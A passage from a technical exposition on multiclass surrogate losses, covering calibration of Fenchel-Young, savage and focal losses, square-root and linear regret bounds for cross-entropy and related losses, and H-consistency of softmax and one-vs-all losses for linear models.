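C(s) = {max_q [Σₖ sₖqₖ − Ω(q)] − [Σₖ sₖpₖ − Ω(p)]} + {Σₖ pₖΩ(eₖ) − Ω(p)}.

The second bracket does not depend on the scores. The first is the amount by which p falls short of the maximum, so it is never negative and is zero when p attains the maximum. If Ω is strictly convex, only one vector attains the maximum, so any minimising scores satisfy q̂(s) = p.

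Sparsemax uses half the sum of squares, Ω(q) = ½Σₖ qₖ². Its probabilities are

q̂ₖ = max(sₖ − τ, 0),

with the threshold τ chosen so that they sum to one. For the scores (2.0, 1.9, 0), the threshold is 1.45 and the probabilities are (0.55, 0.45, 0), where softmax gives (0.49, 0.44, 0.07). The scores (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) minimise the risk in the running example, with a threshold of zero. Unlike softmax, sparsemax can also represent p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) exactly with finite scores, such as (0.6, 0.4, −1).

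Two classes with different scores can both have sparsemax probability zero, so the probabilities preserve the order of the scores only weakly. Pu and colleagues prove that weak order preservation is enough for consistency, including for top-k predictions. They see a drawback in training, because a rival class with probability exactly zero on an example gets no gradient from it. The derivative of the loss on a single example with respect to a rival's score equals that rival's probability, which is always positive under softmax.

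Wang and Scott proved that strict convexity of Ω is enough for a Fenchel-Young loss to be classification calibrated, which earlier work had left open. The proof is in the same paper as their derivative test for losses that depend on score differences.

### Why checking the minimisers is not enough

The loss e^(−s_y), with scores that sum to zero, appeared earlier as an inconsistent loss whose full loss region is admissible. If every class has positive probability, its conditional risk Σₖ pₖe^(−sₖ) still has a single minimiser, sₖ = log pₖ + c, where c makes the scores sum to zero. Applying softmax to these scores returns p exactly, as it does for the minimisers of cross-entropy.

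But at p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), scores such as (t, 2t, −3t) still rank class 2 highest as t grows and the risk falls towards its infimum of zero, as in the earlier example.

No finite scores attain the infimum at this p, so there is no minimiser to check. At every p that has a minimiser, the minimiser gives the right class. The loss is therefore Fisher consistent when Fisher consistency is defined as a condition on exact minimisers, but it is not classification calibrated.

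Writing the loss in terms of the softmax vector q helps explain the failure. When the scores sum to zero, e^(−s_y) = (q₁q₂q₃)^(1/3)/q_y. As q₃ tends to zero, the shared factor drives the losses for labels 1 and 2 to zero together, whichever of the two classes has the higher score. Such scores would give a large loss only on label 3, which never occurs. Cross-entropy has no such shared factor.

One could object that real class probabilities are rarely exactly zero. A small positive probability removes the counterexample but leaves a very small penalty for the wrong ranking. For p = (0.6(1 − ε), 0.4(1 − ε), ε), the least excess risk of any scores with class 2 on top is

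0.0255 · ε^(1/3) · (1 − ε)^(2/3).

| Probability of class 3 | Least excess, e^(−s_y) with scores summing to zero | Least excess, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.0199 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00026 | 0.0201 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0201 |

If a fixed distribution gives every class positive probability at every input, the penalty is positive at each input, so driving the excess surrogate risk to zero still drives the error to the Bayes error. But no single penalty holds for all such distributions, so we can't bound the error from the excess surrogate risk unless we also know how small the class probabilities can be.

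### What Wang and Scott proved

Wang and Scott found that some published proofs for Gamma-Phi losses cover only probability vectors with no zero entries. These include Zhang's 2004 argument for the case γ(x) = x and a 2009 proof for the coherence loss, a version of cross-entropy with an adjustable temperature and margin. Wang and Scott also list a 2019 paper on a noise-robust logistic loss as having the same gap.

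Wang and Scott's own theorem covers the first two cases. It requires γ to be unbounded with a positive slope everywhere, but γ need not be convex. The theorem also applies to the multiclass sigmoid loss, which adds up a bounded, S-shaped penalty for each rival class. Wang and Scott describe their result as the first full proof of calibration for a family of non-convex multiclass losses.

The difficulty in the proof is that scores approaching the minimum risk may diverge, so that there is no point at which to set derivatives to zero. The proof works around this in four steps:

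1. Suppose the loss is not calibrated. Then for some p there are scores that keep a less probable class y on top while their risk approaches the minimum.
2. Subtract the highest score from all of them and sort them in the order of the class probabilities, neither of which raises the risk. Along a subsequence, every score then either converges to a finite value or falls to minus infinity.
3. Fix the converging scores at their limits and drop the other classes. The fixed scores exactly minimise the conditional risk of a smaller problem that contains only the remaining classes, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one.
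4. In this smaller problem, class y ties with a more probable class. The derivatives at a finite minimum are zero, and with γ′ > 0 and φ′(0) < 0 this forces the two classes to have equal probability, which is a contradiction.

A loss that is calibrated for K classes must therefore also be calibrated for every smaller number of them.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári had proposed a weaker condition, that γ only be strictly increasing. They argued that the loss then ranks the classes correctly, and concluded that it is calibrated. But their definition of correct ranking covers only probability vectors with no zero entries. In the same discussion, they note that losses of the form φ(s_y) with scores summing to zero can rank correctly on those vectors and still be inconsistent in general.

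Wang and Scott's counterexample uses φ(t) = e^(−t) and

γ(x) = 1 − (x − 1)² for x < 1, and 1 + 2(x − 1)² for x ≥ 1.

This function is strictly increasing, but its slope is zero at x = 1. With e^(−t) as φ, the total x equals 1 when the true class ties with one rival and every other class has a negligible softmax probability. Take p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) again and let the score of class 3 fall to minus infinity. If class 1 leads class 2 by d > 0, the risk tends to

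1 − 0.6(1 − e^(−d))² + 0.8(e^d − 1)²,

which is always above 1, because e^d − 1 is larger than 1 − e^(−d). A lead for class 2 also costs more than 1, so the infimum is 1 and the best scores tie the two classes. The scores (0, 1/t, −t) approach it with class 2 always on top.

When all three classes have positive probability, this loss ranks them correctly. Class 3 then keeps some softmax probability, so a tie between classes 1 and 2 occurs at an x above 1, where the slope of γ is positive.

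### The savage loss

Wang and Scott's theorem does not cover the savage loss, because the loss's γ never exceeds 1, and they describe its calibration for three or more classes as unknown. The theorem also excludes generalised cross-entropy and mean absolute error, which are bounded too, and the focal loss, whose γ fails the condition at x = 0 because its slope there is zero. All four cases can be settled directly by replacing the scores with their softmax vector and including the vectors with zero entries, which softmax approaches but never reaches.

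The loss has the form ℓ(q_y), where ℓ is continuous and strictly decreasing. The set of all probability vectors, including those with zero entries, is closed and bounded, so the conditional risk Σₖ pₖℓ(qₖ) has a minimum on it. The risk also has a minimum on the subset where a given class y has the highest entry. The loss is calibrated if the second minimum is larger than the first whenever some class m is more probable than y.

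Let q be the best vector with y on top. If q_m is smaller than q_y, swapping the two entries lowers the risk by

(p_m − p_y)(ℓ(q_m) − ℓ(q_y)),

which is positive. If the two entries tie at some value a, then moving a small amount of probability from y to m changes the risk at the rate (p_m − p_y)ℓ′(a). This is negative if ℓ′(a) is, so in both cases a better vector exists. A highest entry among K classes is at least 1/K, and two tied entries are at most one half each. It is therefore enough for ℓ to have a negative slope between 1/K and ½.

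The savage loss has ℓ′(a) = −2(1 − a), which is at most −1 in this range, so the multiclass savage loss is classification calibrated for any number of classes. Wang and Scott's version with φ(t) = e^(−2t) only doubles the scores before the softmax, so the same argument applies.

The slope is also negative for mean absolute error, generalised cross-entropy and the focal loss, so these losses are calibrated. For the focal loss, this strengthens the theorem of Charoenphakdee and colleagues, whose definition of calibration refers only to minimisers. Wang and Scott's counterexample fails the test only at a = ½, where ℓ has slope zero. This point corresponds to the total x = 1 in their example.

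With the savage loss, the lowest conditional risk can rise only slightly when a less probable class has the highest score. In the running example, it is 0.383 when class 1 has the highest score, 0.385 when class 2 does and 0.444 when class 3 does. At p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), it is 0.24 when class 1 has the highest score and 0.25 when class 2 does.

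## How much zero-one error a cross-entropy gap allows

Zhang's theorem bounds the excess zero-one error by ε + (excess cross-entropy)/δ but gives no value for δ. For softmax cross-entropy, δ has an exact formula, which implies that the excess zero-one error is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy, for any number of classes.

### The calibration function

If a model predicts class j at an input where class m is most probable, its zero-one excess there is the gap p_m − pⱼ. A surrogate's calibration function δ(ε) is the smallest conditional surrogate excess that any scores can have, for any class probabilities p, when this gap is ε. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári credit the general theory to Steinwart (2007).

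A bound on the whole risk follows by averaging. Let ε(x) be the gap at input x and Δ the excess surrogate risk. The surrogate excess at x is at least δ(ε(x)), so Δ is at least the average of δ(ε(X)). Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. If δ is convex, then

δ(excess zero-one error) ≤ Δ.

If δ isn't convex, the same argument works with the largest convex function that lies below it.

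### The formula for cross-entropy

The conditional excess of cross-entropy is D(p‖q), where q is the softmax vector. If class j has the highest score, then qⱼ ≥ q_m, although p_m > pⱼ. The divergence under this constraint is smallest when qⱼ = q_m, because whenever qⱼ > q_m, moving q slightly towards p lowers the divergence without breaking the constraint. The two classes then act like a single class of probability T = p_m + pⱼ, so the best q gives each of them T/2 and gives every other class its true probability.

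Since p_m = (T + ε)/2 and pⱼ = (T − ε)/2, the cost is

T · h(ε/T), where h(t) = ½[(1 + t) log(1 + t) + (1 − t) log(1 − t)].

If a third class is more probable than T/2, class j must overtake it too, which requires a larger cross-entropy gap. The formula is therefore a lower bound on the gap in general, and it is exact when no such class exists.

The worst case is the value of T that makes this cost smallest. Because h is convex and h(0) = 0, the ratio h(t)/t increases with t, so T · h(ε/T) decreases as T grows. The cost is smallest at T = 1, when the two classes have all the probability, so

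δ(ε) = ½[(1 + ε) log(1 + ε) + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)].

The number of classes does not appear because the worst case always involves only two. The function and its slope are both zero at ε = 0, and its second derivative, 1/(1 − ε²), is at least 1. Hence δ(ε) ≥ ε²/2, and

excess zero-one error ≤ √(2Δ).

In the running example, classes 1 and 2 have a probability gap of 0.08 and a total probability of 0.82. Predicting class 2 therefore raises cross-entropy at least 0.0039 nats above its minimum, compared with 0.0032 in the worst case for that gap. Predicting class 3, which has a gap of 0.27 from class 1, raises it by at least 0.063 nats, compared with 0.037 in the worst case.

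### What the bound says in numbers

If a classifier's cross-entropy is within 0.01 nats of the minimum, its zero-one error is at most 0.14 above the minimum. For a gap of 0.0001 nats, the bound is 0.014. Reducing the cross-entropy gap by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on extra error by a factor of 10.

The bound is tight. If two classes have probabilities 0.57 and 0.43 at every input, and the model puts the second very slightly ahead, the excess cross-entropy is about 0.0098 nats and the excess error is 0.14. This worst case spreads the excess cross-entropy evenly over all inputs. If the same average of about 0.01 nats comes entirely from a tenth of the inputs, each of them has an excess of 0.1 nats, which allows an excess error of at most 0.44 on those inputs and 0.044 overall.

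Jensen's inequality makes the bound much tighter. Without it, putting δ = ε²/2 into Zhang's inequality and choosing the best ε gives a bound of 1.5 · (4Δ)^(1/3), which is 0.51 at Δ = 0.01.

The excess Δ is the model's cross-entropy minus the average entropy of the labels. That entropy is usually unknown, but it is never negative, so the cross-entropy can safely replace Δ in the bound. But the resulting bound can be useless. In the running example, a model with a cross-entropy of 1.046 has an excess of only 0.01, yet the bound computed from 1.046 is above 1.

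The excess in this bound is measured against all scoring functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* extends such bounds to restricted classes, where they contain an extra term called the minimizability gap.

### Two-class losses compared

For a convex margin loss φ that passes the two-class test, the cheapest wrong score is f = 0. If the two classes differ in probability by ε, then

δ(ε) = φ(0) − min over f of [½(1 + ε)φ(f) + ½(1 − ε)φ(−f)].

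| Loss φ(t) | Calibration function | Least excess for a gap of 0.08 | Extra error allowed by an excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(1 − t, 0) | ε | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Squared, (1 − t)² | ε² | 0.0064 | 0.10 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | 1 − √(1 − ε²) | 0.0032 | 0.14 |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−t)) | same as softmax cross-entropy | 0.0032 | 0.14 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its calibration function by the same constant, so the difference between the squared and logistic losses matters little. The difference between ε and ε² matters more because no rescaling removes it.

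The power of ε depends on the curvature of the loss at zero. Moving the score from 0 to a small f changes the conditional risk by about εφ′(0)f + ½φ″(0)f². The first term is the gain from leaning towards the likelier class, and the second is the cost of curvature. The best f is proportional to ε, and the gain at that f is

ε² φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)).

The total gain is ε²/2 for the logistic and exponential losses and ε² for the squared loss. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its gain grows at rate ε until the score reaches the corner at 1, for a total of ε.

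In *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved the square-root rate for smooth margin losses in general, with matching upper and lower bounds. They also extended it to smooth multiclass losses, including those commonly used to train neural networks.

### Losses with a linear bound

Mean absolute error, 1 − q_y, has a linear bound for any number of classes. Its conditional excess is

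Σₖ qₖ(p_m − pₖ).

Every term is non-negative, and the predicted class j has qⱼ ≥ 1/K because it has the largest of K probabilities that sum to one. The excess is therefore at least (p_m − pⱼ)/K. Averaging over inputs gives

excess zero-one error ≤ K · (excess mean absolute error).

Some distributions attain the factor K. Suppose K − 1 classes are equally likely, the last class never occurs, and the softmax probabilities are equal except that the last class's is negligibly larger. Then only the last term of the sum is nonzero, and it equals the gap divided by K. With a thousand classes, the linear bound is informative only if the excess is below 0.001.

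The same argument applies to the Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge loss, which divides a total of K among the classes instead of a total of 1. The predicted class gets at least 1, so the zero-one excess is at most the surrogate excess, with no factor of K. In the running example, predicting class 2 gives a surrogate excess of at least 0.12 and a zero-one excess of 0.08.

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) proves that every consistent polyhedral loss has a linear regret bound. Such a loss is piecewise linear, so its minimum conditional risk is a piecewise linear function of p. When p crosses the boundary where the best prediction changes, the excess surrogate risk from keeping the old scores grows in proportion to the distance past the boundary. The constant in the bound is the product of three numbers, one depending on the target loss, one on the surrogate and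 one on the decision rule.

A linear bound does not guarantee faster learning. Frongillo and Waggoner note that with n training examples, the excess risk of a polyhedral loss typically falls as 1/√n, and the zero-one excess falls at the same rate. The excess risk of a smooth loss can fall as 1/n, but the square root in its bound gives a rate of 1/√n for the zero-one excess.

### When close calls are rare

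The square-root bound is tight only if the model makes mistakes mainly where the top two classes are nearly tied. The Mammen-Tsybakov condition limits how common such inputs are. One form of it requires that, for every classifier,

P(the prediction is not a most probable class) ≤ c · (excess zero-one error)^β

for some constant c and some β between 0 and 1. A larger β means fewer close calls, because a classifier that is often suboptimal must then have a substantial excess error. With β = 0 and c = 1, the condition holds for every distribution.

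Bartlett and colleagues used the condition to improve the calibration function for two classes, and Ávila Pires and Szepesvári extended the result to more. For cross-entropy, the improved rate follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let E be the excess zero-one error, which is the average of ε(X). Since ε(X) is zero wherever the prediction is optimal,

E ≤ √( E[ε(X)²] · P(the prediction is not a most probable class) ) ≤ √( 2Δ · cE^β ).

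Solving for E gives

E ≤ (2cΔ)^(1/(2−β)).

With β = 0 and c = 1, this is the square-root bound again. As β rises to 1, the bound becomes linear.

As an example between the two extremes, suppose the gap between the two most probable classes is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across inputs. A classifier that errs on a fraction P of the inputs has the lowest excess error, P²/2, when those inputs have the smallest gaps. So P ≤ √(2E), which gives β = ½ and c = √2, and the bound becomes 2Δ^(2/3). At Δ = 0.0001, it allows 0.0043 of extra error, compared with 0.014 from the square-root bound.

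If every input has a gap of at least g, then β = 1 and c = 1/g, and the excess error is at most 2Δ/g. For a gap of 0.08 everywhere, this bound is 25Δ, which is tighter than the square-root bound only when Δ is below 0.0032. When the label is certain at every input, each misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 nats, so the error rate is at most 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 times the average cross-entropy.

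With β = 1, the fast learning rate of a smooth loss also carries over to zero-one error. If the excess cross-entropy falls as 1/n, so does the excess error.

### Smooth convex losses with a linear bound

Before 2025, the known losses with linear bounds were either not convex, like mean absolute error, or had corners, like the hinge losses. Smoothness speeds up optimisation, because after T steps of gradient descent the excess shrinks like 1/T on a smooth convex function and like 1/√T on one with corners. Frongillo and Waggoner had proved that a loss that is both smooth and strongly convex near a decision boundary cannot have a bound better than a square root. Their theorem does not rule out a linear bound for a smooth convex loss with no curvature near the boundary.

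Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, found such a loss for every target loss with finitely many predictions. They start from a Fenchel-Young loss and subtract the lowest possible target error from its convex function Ω. For zero-one error and the function that generates cross-entropy, the new function is

Ω(q) = Σₖ qₖ log qₖ − (1 − maxₖ qₖ).

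The added term has a corner wherever the most probable class changes. The resulting loss can be computed in three steps:

1. Find the threshold τ at which the total amount by which the scores exceed τ is exactly 1.
2. Lower every score above τ to τ, and write πₖ for the amount removed from class k.
3. The loss is 1 + log Σₖ e^(min(sₖ, τ)) − s_y.

Softmax applied to the lowered scores gives an estimate q̂ of the class probabilities, and q̂ equals p at the minimiser if every class has positive probability. In the running example, the minimising scores are about (0.20, −0.99, −1.71), which are the cross-entropy minimisers with 1 added to the score of class 1. The most probable class therefore leads by more than 1 even when the probabilities are close.

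The conditional excess splits into two parts:

D(p‖q̂) + Σₖ πₖ(p_m − pₖ).

The first part has the same form as the cross-entropy excess. The second has the same form as the mean absolute error excess, with π in place of the softmax vector. The class with the highest score also has the highest πₖ, which is at least 1/K, so the zero-one excess is at most K times the surrogate excess. In the running example, predicting class 2 gives a surrogate excess of at least 0.0039 + 0.04 ≈ 0.044, about eleven times the minimum under cross-entropy.

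The loss is not strongly convex, because if two classes both score above τ, moving a little score from one to the other leaves the lowered scores unchanged, so the loss changes linearly. Computing each gradient also requires sorting the K scores, but prediction uses the ordinary argmax. Cao and colleagues show that predicting class k at random with probability πₖ reduces the factor K to 1 on average.

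Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, proposed an explicit formula instead. Their margin loss is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1, joined to curved tails whose slopes match at the joins. The exponential version is

- φ(t) = e^(1−t) for t > 1,
- φ(t) = 2 − t for t from −1 to 1, and
- φ(t) = e^(−1−t) + 2 for t < −1.

With two classes, its calibration function is ε + 1 − √(1 − ε²), the sum of the hinge and exponential functions in the table above. The zero-one excess is therefore at most the surrogate excess. This is compatible with the universal square-root rate, which assumes positive curvature at zero, because the loss has no curvature between −1 and 1. The drawback is that when the two classes are equally likely, every score in that range is a minimiser. Mohri and Zhong also varied the width of the straight part. If it runs from −w to w, the bound becomes Δ/w,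 which grows without limit as w approaches zero.

For more classes, they sum φ(s_y − sⱼ) over the wrong classes and state the same linear bound, but this theorem is incorrect. The proof assumes that one score vector can give every pair of classes its best margin. In the exponential version, the best margin for two classes is 1 plus half the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the running example, the best margins are 1.10 for classes 1 and 2, 1.36 for classes 2 and 3, and 1.46 for classes 1 and 3. No score vector gives all three, because the margin for classes 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.46.

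The minimum conditional risk there is 3.426, and the best scores with class 2 on top have a risk of 3.447. The wrong prediction therefore has an excess surrogate risk of only 0.021, although the stated bound requires at least 0.08. If the probabilities are (0.43, 0.39, 0.18) instead, the gap between the top two halves to 0.04 and the excess surrogate risk falls to a quarter, 0.0052. The square-root rate applies again because the scores of classes 1 and 2 both exceed that of class 3 by more than 1, where the loss is curved. Moving score between classes 1 and 2 then affects the risk as it would under an ordinary smooth loss.

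Mohri and Zhong also tested a version of the loss that is curved only for margins above 1. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels corrupted, mostly those of ambiguous images, it reached 80.5% test accuracy, compared with 77.8% for cross-entropy. They attribute the gain to the loss's constant slope on misclassified examples, which does not depend on the multiclass bound.

| Multiclass loss | Least excess when class 2 is on top, running example | Bound on excess zero-one error | Convex | Differentiable |
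|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.0039 | √(2Δ) | yes | yes |
| Squared error to the one-hot label | 0.0032 | √(2Δ) | yes | yes |
| Mean absolute error | 0.04 | KΔ | no | yes |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge | 0.12 | Δ | yes | no |
| Cao and colleagues' loss | 0.044 | KΔ | yes | yes |
| Linear-core, exponential version | 0.021 | no linear bound | yes | yes |

The squared-error entry follows from setting the scores of both classes to the average of their probabilities. Each score is then off by ε/2, so the excess squared error is 2(ε/2)² = ε²/2.

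### The converse fails

A small excess cross-entropy guarantees a small excess zero-one error, but a model can have no excess zero-one error and still have a large excess cross-entropy. Suppose there are a thousand classes and the input determines the label. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.002 and divides the rest equally among the others never makes an error. Its excess cross-entropy is log 500 ≈ 6.2 nats, not far below the 6.9 nats of a model that gives all classes the same probability.

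The excess cross-entropy from overconfidence has no such limit. In the running example, the scores (9, 1, 0) had an excess of 3.545 nats despite predicting the best class. The scores (t, 0, 0) also predict the best class for every positive t, but once t is large, each unit added to t raises the excess by about 0.55 nats.

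## When the model cannot represent the optimal scores

The guarantees so far assume that the scores at one input place no limit on the scores at another. A real model has a limited set of scoring functions, its hypothesis class H, and the same parameters produce the scores at every input. A change that improves the scores at one input can therefore make them worse at others.

When H does not contain the optimal scores, minimising the cross-entropy risk over H gives the model whose probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones, because the entropy part of the risk does not depend on the model. That model need not have the lowest zero-one error in H.

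### A model with one weight

Consider two classes and a model with scores (wx, 0), whose only parameter is the weight w. The model predicts class 1 if wx is positive. Suppose 80% of examples have x = 1 and label 1, and the other 20% have x = 10 and label 2. Both inputs are positive, so the model predicts the same class for both. It errs on 20% of examples if w is positive and 80% if w is negative.

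The cross-entropy is

R(w) = 0.8 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^(10w)),

which is lowest at w ≈ −0.13.

| w | Probability of class 1 at x = 1 | Probability of class 1 at x = 10 | Cross-entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.00005 | 1.051 | 80% |
| −0.13 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.656 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.778 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 | 2.251 | 20% |

The score at x = 10 is always ten times the score at x = 1, so a positive weight makes the model far more confident in its wrong prediction at x = 10 than in its correct one at x = 1. With w = 1, the loss on each example at x = 10 is 10 nats. The minimiser avoids this loss by misclassifying the common input, x = 1, by a small margin.

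Another convex loss would not help. For a convex margin loss φ, the slope of the risk at w = 0 is φ′(0)(0.8 − 0.2a), where a is the position of the rarer input. If φ passes the two-class test, φ′(0) is negative, so when a > 4 the slope is positive and the minimising w is negative. For example, the hinge loss has its minimum at w = −0.1 when a = 10.

A larger model class helps. With an intercept, the model can use the scores (5 − x, 0), which classify both inputs correctly with a cross-entropy of 0.016.

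When the top two classes have similar probabilities, a few distant inputs can change the prediction. Suppose 98% of inputs have x = 1 and class probabilities (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), and the scores are (wx, 0, −0.72). With w = 0.196, the model matches these probabilities. If the other 2% of inputs have x = 10 and always have label 2, the weight that minimises cross-entropy is about −0.05, and class 2 gets the highest score everywhere. The error is then 0.617, whereas any positive weight gives class 1 the highest score everywhere and an error of 0.559. The minimising weight becomes negative once the distant inputs make up more than about 1.2% of the data.

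Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, used a similar one-dimensional construction to prove that, for any convex loss and any ν > 0, there are data on which some linear rule misclassifies at most a fraction ν of the examples, while the linear rule that minimises the loss has an error arbitrarily close to 1. Their linear rules include an intercept, so adding one fixes the example above but does not prevent this failure for linear models in general.

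A useful guarantee is possible if the good linear rule also has a margin. Suppose its scores lie between −B and B, and all but a share ν of the examples have a margin of at least 1. The hinge loss is zero on those examples and at most B + 1 on the rest, so the lowest hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the hinge minimiser's error is also at most (B + 1)ν. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than a factor of two. Their lower bounds grow with B² for the squared hinge and with e^B for the exponential loss, but only linearly in B for the logistic loss. In the one-weight example, w = 1 gives B = 10 and ν = 0.2, so the hinge bound is 2.2, which is no use because the error cannot exceed 1.

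### Consistency within a class

*Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (Long and Servedio, 2013) defines a loss as H-consistent if, for every data distribution, whenever the surrogate risk of members of H approaches the lowest surrogate risk in H, their zero-one error approaches the lowest zero-one error in H. If H contains every measurable function, this is ordinary consistency. The one-weight example shows that cross-entropy is not H-consistent for scores of the form (wx, 0).

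Realizable H-consistency is a weaker form of H-consistency that covers only distributions that some member of H classifies without error. For these distributions, the error must approach zero as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum in H.

Softmax cross-entropy has this property if H is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all of a member's scores by a positive constant gives another member. Linear models satisfy this condition, as do networks with a linear last layer and no limit on its weights. *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification* (2024) proves the result for cross-entropy, the multiclass exponential loss, generalised cross-entropy and mean absolute error.

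1. A wrong prediction costs at least log 2, because the true class then has a softmax probability of at most one half. As noted earlier for certain labels, the error is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by log 2.
2. Scaling up a perfect classifier drives its cross-entropy to zero. Let g(x) > 0 be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. After multiplying the scores by t, the loss at x is at most log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−t·g(x))). For any η > 0, there is a κ > 0 such that the lead is below κ on at most a share η of the inputs, where the loss is at most log K. The risk is then at most η log K + log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−tκ)). The second term vanishes as t grows, and η can be as small as we like.

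The lowest risk in H is therefore zero, and any member with a risk of δ has an error of at most δ/log 2. In the example with an intercept, doubling the scores (5 − x, 0) lowers the cross-entropy from 0.016 to 0.0003.

The scaling condition is necessary for this argument. Suppose the scores are (w·x, 0) with two-dimensional inputs, where 80% of examples are at (1, 0) with label 1 and 20% are at (1, −0.5) with label 2. The weights w = (0.3, 0.9), whose length is below 1, classify every example correctly. But among all w of length at most 1, cross-entropy is lowest at about (0.86, 0.51), which predicts class 1 for every example and so misclassifies 20% of them. The minimiser classifies both inputs correctly only once the limit on the length is above about 3.8.

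### One-vs-all losses and linear models

Long and Servedio introduced realizable H-consistency to explain a surprising experiment. They multiplied a 10 × 2 matrix by a 2 × 100 matrix, both with random normal entries, to get a 100-dimensional weight vector for each of ten classes. They drew inputs uniformly from the unit ball and labelled each with the class whose weight vector gave the highest score, so a linear model can classify the data perfectly.

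Linear models trained for 100 passes over 10,000 examples had an average test accuracy, across five data sets, of 94.4% with the Crammer-Singer loss, which is inconsistent, and 87.5% with a consistent loss. On one of the data sets, the accuracies were 94.2% and 82.6%.

Long and Servedio call the consistent loss "logit", but it is the one-vs-all logistic loss, not softmax cross-entropy:

−s_y + Σⱼ log(1 + e^(sⱼ)), compared with −s_y + log Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) for softmax.

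The one-vs-all loss penalises a high score for a wrong class even if the true class scores much higher, whereas the Crammer-Singer loss and softmax cross-entropy depend only on the differences between scores. In the experiment, the ten weight vectors lie in a two-dimensional plane, so an accurate linear model often has to give high scores to several classes.

Long and Servedio proved that the one-vs-all loss can fail on linearly separable data even when it is minimised over the whole population. Their example has eight classes with one input each, and the inputs are equally spaced around the unit circle. Going around the circle, the inputs alternate between probability 0.2 and probability 0.05. A linear classifier with the eight inputs as its weight vectors classifies every input correctly, because each input has a larger inner product with itself than with any other.

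By symmetry, each class's weight vector at the one-vs-all minimum points towards that class's input. Its length is about 2.08 for the common classes and 0.40 for the rare ones. At a rare input, the correct class scores 0.40, while the two neighbouring common classes each score 2.08/√2 ≈ 1.47. The model gets all four rare inputs wrong, so its error is 20%. Softmax cross-entropy has no such minimum, because scaling up the perfect classifier drives its loss to zero.

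Long and Servedio's theorem covers every loss of the form −s_y + Σⱼ ℓ(sⱼ) in which ℓ is positive, smooth and strictly convex and meets two growth conditions. They apply the same construction to the squared error and again get an error of at least one fifth. Both losses recover the true class probabilities when the scoring functions are unrestricted. Long and Servedio also proved that the Crammer-Singer loss is realizable H-consistent for any class of scoring functions closed under scaling.

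Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, responded that the Crammer-Singer result is less surprising than it seems. In realizable data, the correct class has probability 1 at every input, so the majority condition holds and the Crammer-Singer loss is calibrated for these distributions. The one-vs-all logistic loss is also calibrated, so its failure must come from the scoring functions.

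A linear multiclass model gives each class a convex region that can have several flat sides. In the eight-class example, each region is a 45-degree wedge. A one-vs-all loss trains each class's score to be positive inside its region and negative outside. A linear score cannot do this for a wedge, because it is positive on one whole side of a flat boundary.

Zhang and Agarwal's solution is to change the scoring functions and keep the loss. They replace each linear score with its lead over the best rival:

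f_y(x) = (w_y·x + b_y) − max over j ≠ y of (wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

This score is non-negative exactly when y has the highest linear score. The new functions have the same parameters and predictions as the linear model, but with them the one-vs-all logistic loss is consistent for linear models on realizable data. The proof has the same two steps as for softmax. If a prediction is wrong, some wrong class has a non-negative f, so the loss on that example is at least log 2. Scaling up a perfect classifier drives the loss to zero.

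On a four-class problem with two features, changing the scoring functions raised the accuracy of the one-vs-all logistic loss from 88.6% to 98.6%. On a second problem with 100 features and ten classes, the corrected one-vs-all losses performed as well as softmax cross-entropy and Crammer-Singer, and all approached the best linear accuracy.

The disadvantage is that the training problem is no longer convex, and the K classifiers can no longer be trained separately. On seven real data sets, the new functions improved the results of the one-vs-all logistic loss on five and worsened them on two. Zhang and Agarwal do not recommend the method for general use, because training takes two to three times as long as with softmax or Crammer-Singer, and those losses usually do about as well.

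### When no member of H is perfect

The realizable test does not cover data on which even the best member of H makes some errors. If the inputs are spread out regularly, a convex loss does much better than in Ben-David and colleagues' worst case. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studies linear two-class rules with no intercept, where OPT is the error of the best such rule. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches an error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad family of well-behaved input distributions.

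Ji and colleagues proved that this rate is the best possible for the family, by constructing a distribution in the plane with three main parts:

- Most of the probability is spread over a disc. The true boundary is its vertical diameter, with label +1 on the right.
- A share OPT of the examples lies in two small squares with wrong labels. A longer weight vector costs more on these examples, which limits its length to order 1/√OPT.
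- Two thin strips of correctly labelled examples lie within √OPT of the boundary. Because the weight vector is limited in length, their scores stay small, so tilting the boundary can still lower their loss.

The minimiser tilts the boundary by an angle of order √OPT, so it misclassifies a fraction of the disc that is also of order √OPT. Its error is provably at least √OPT/(60π). This bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%, so the theorem shows how the error scales but gives little information about a problem where the best rule errs 1% of the time.

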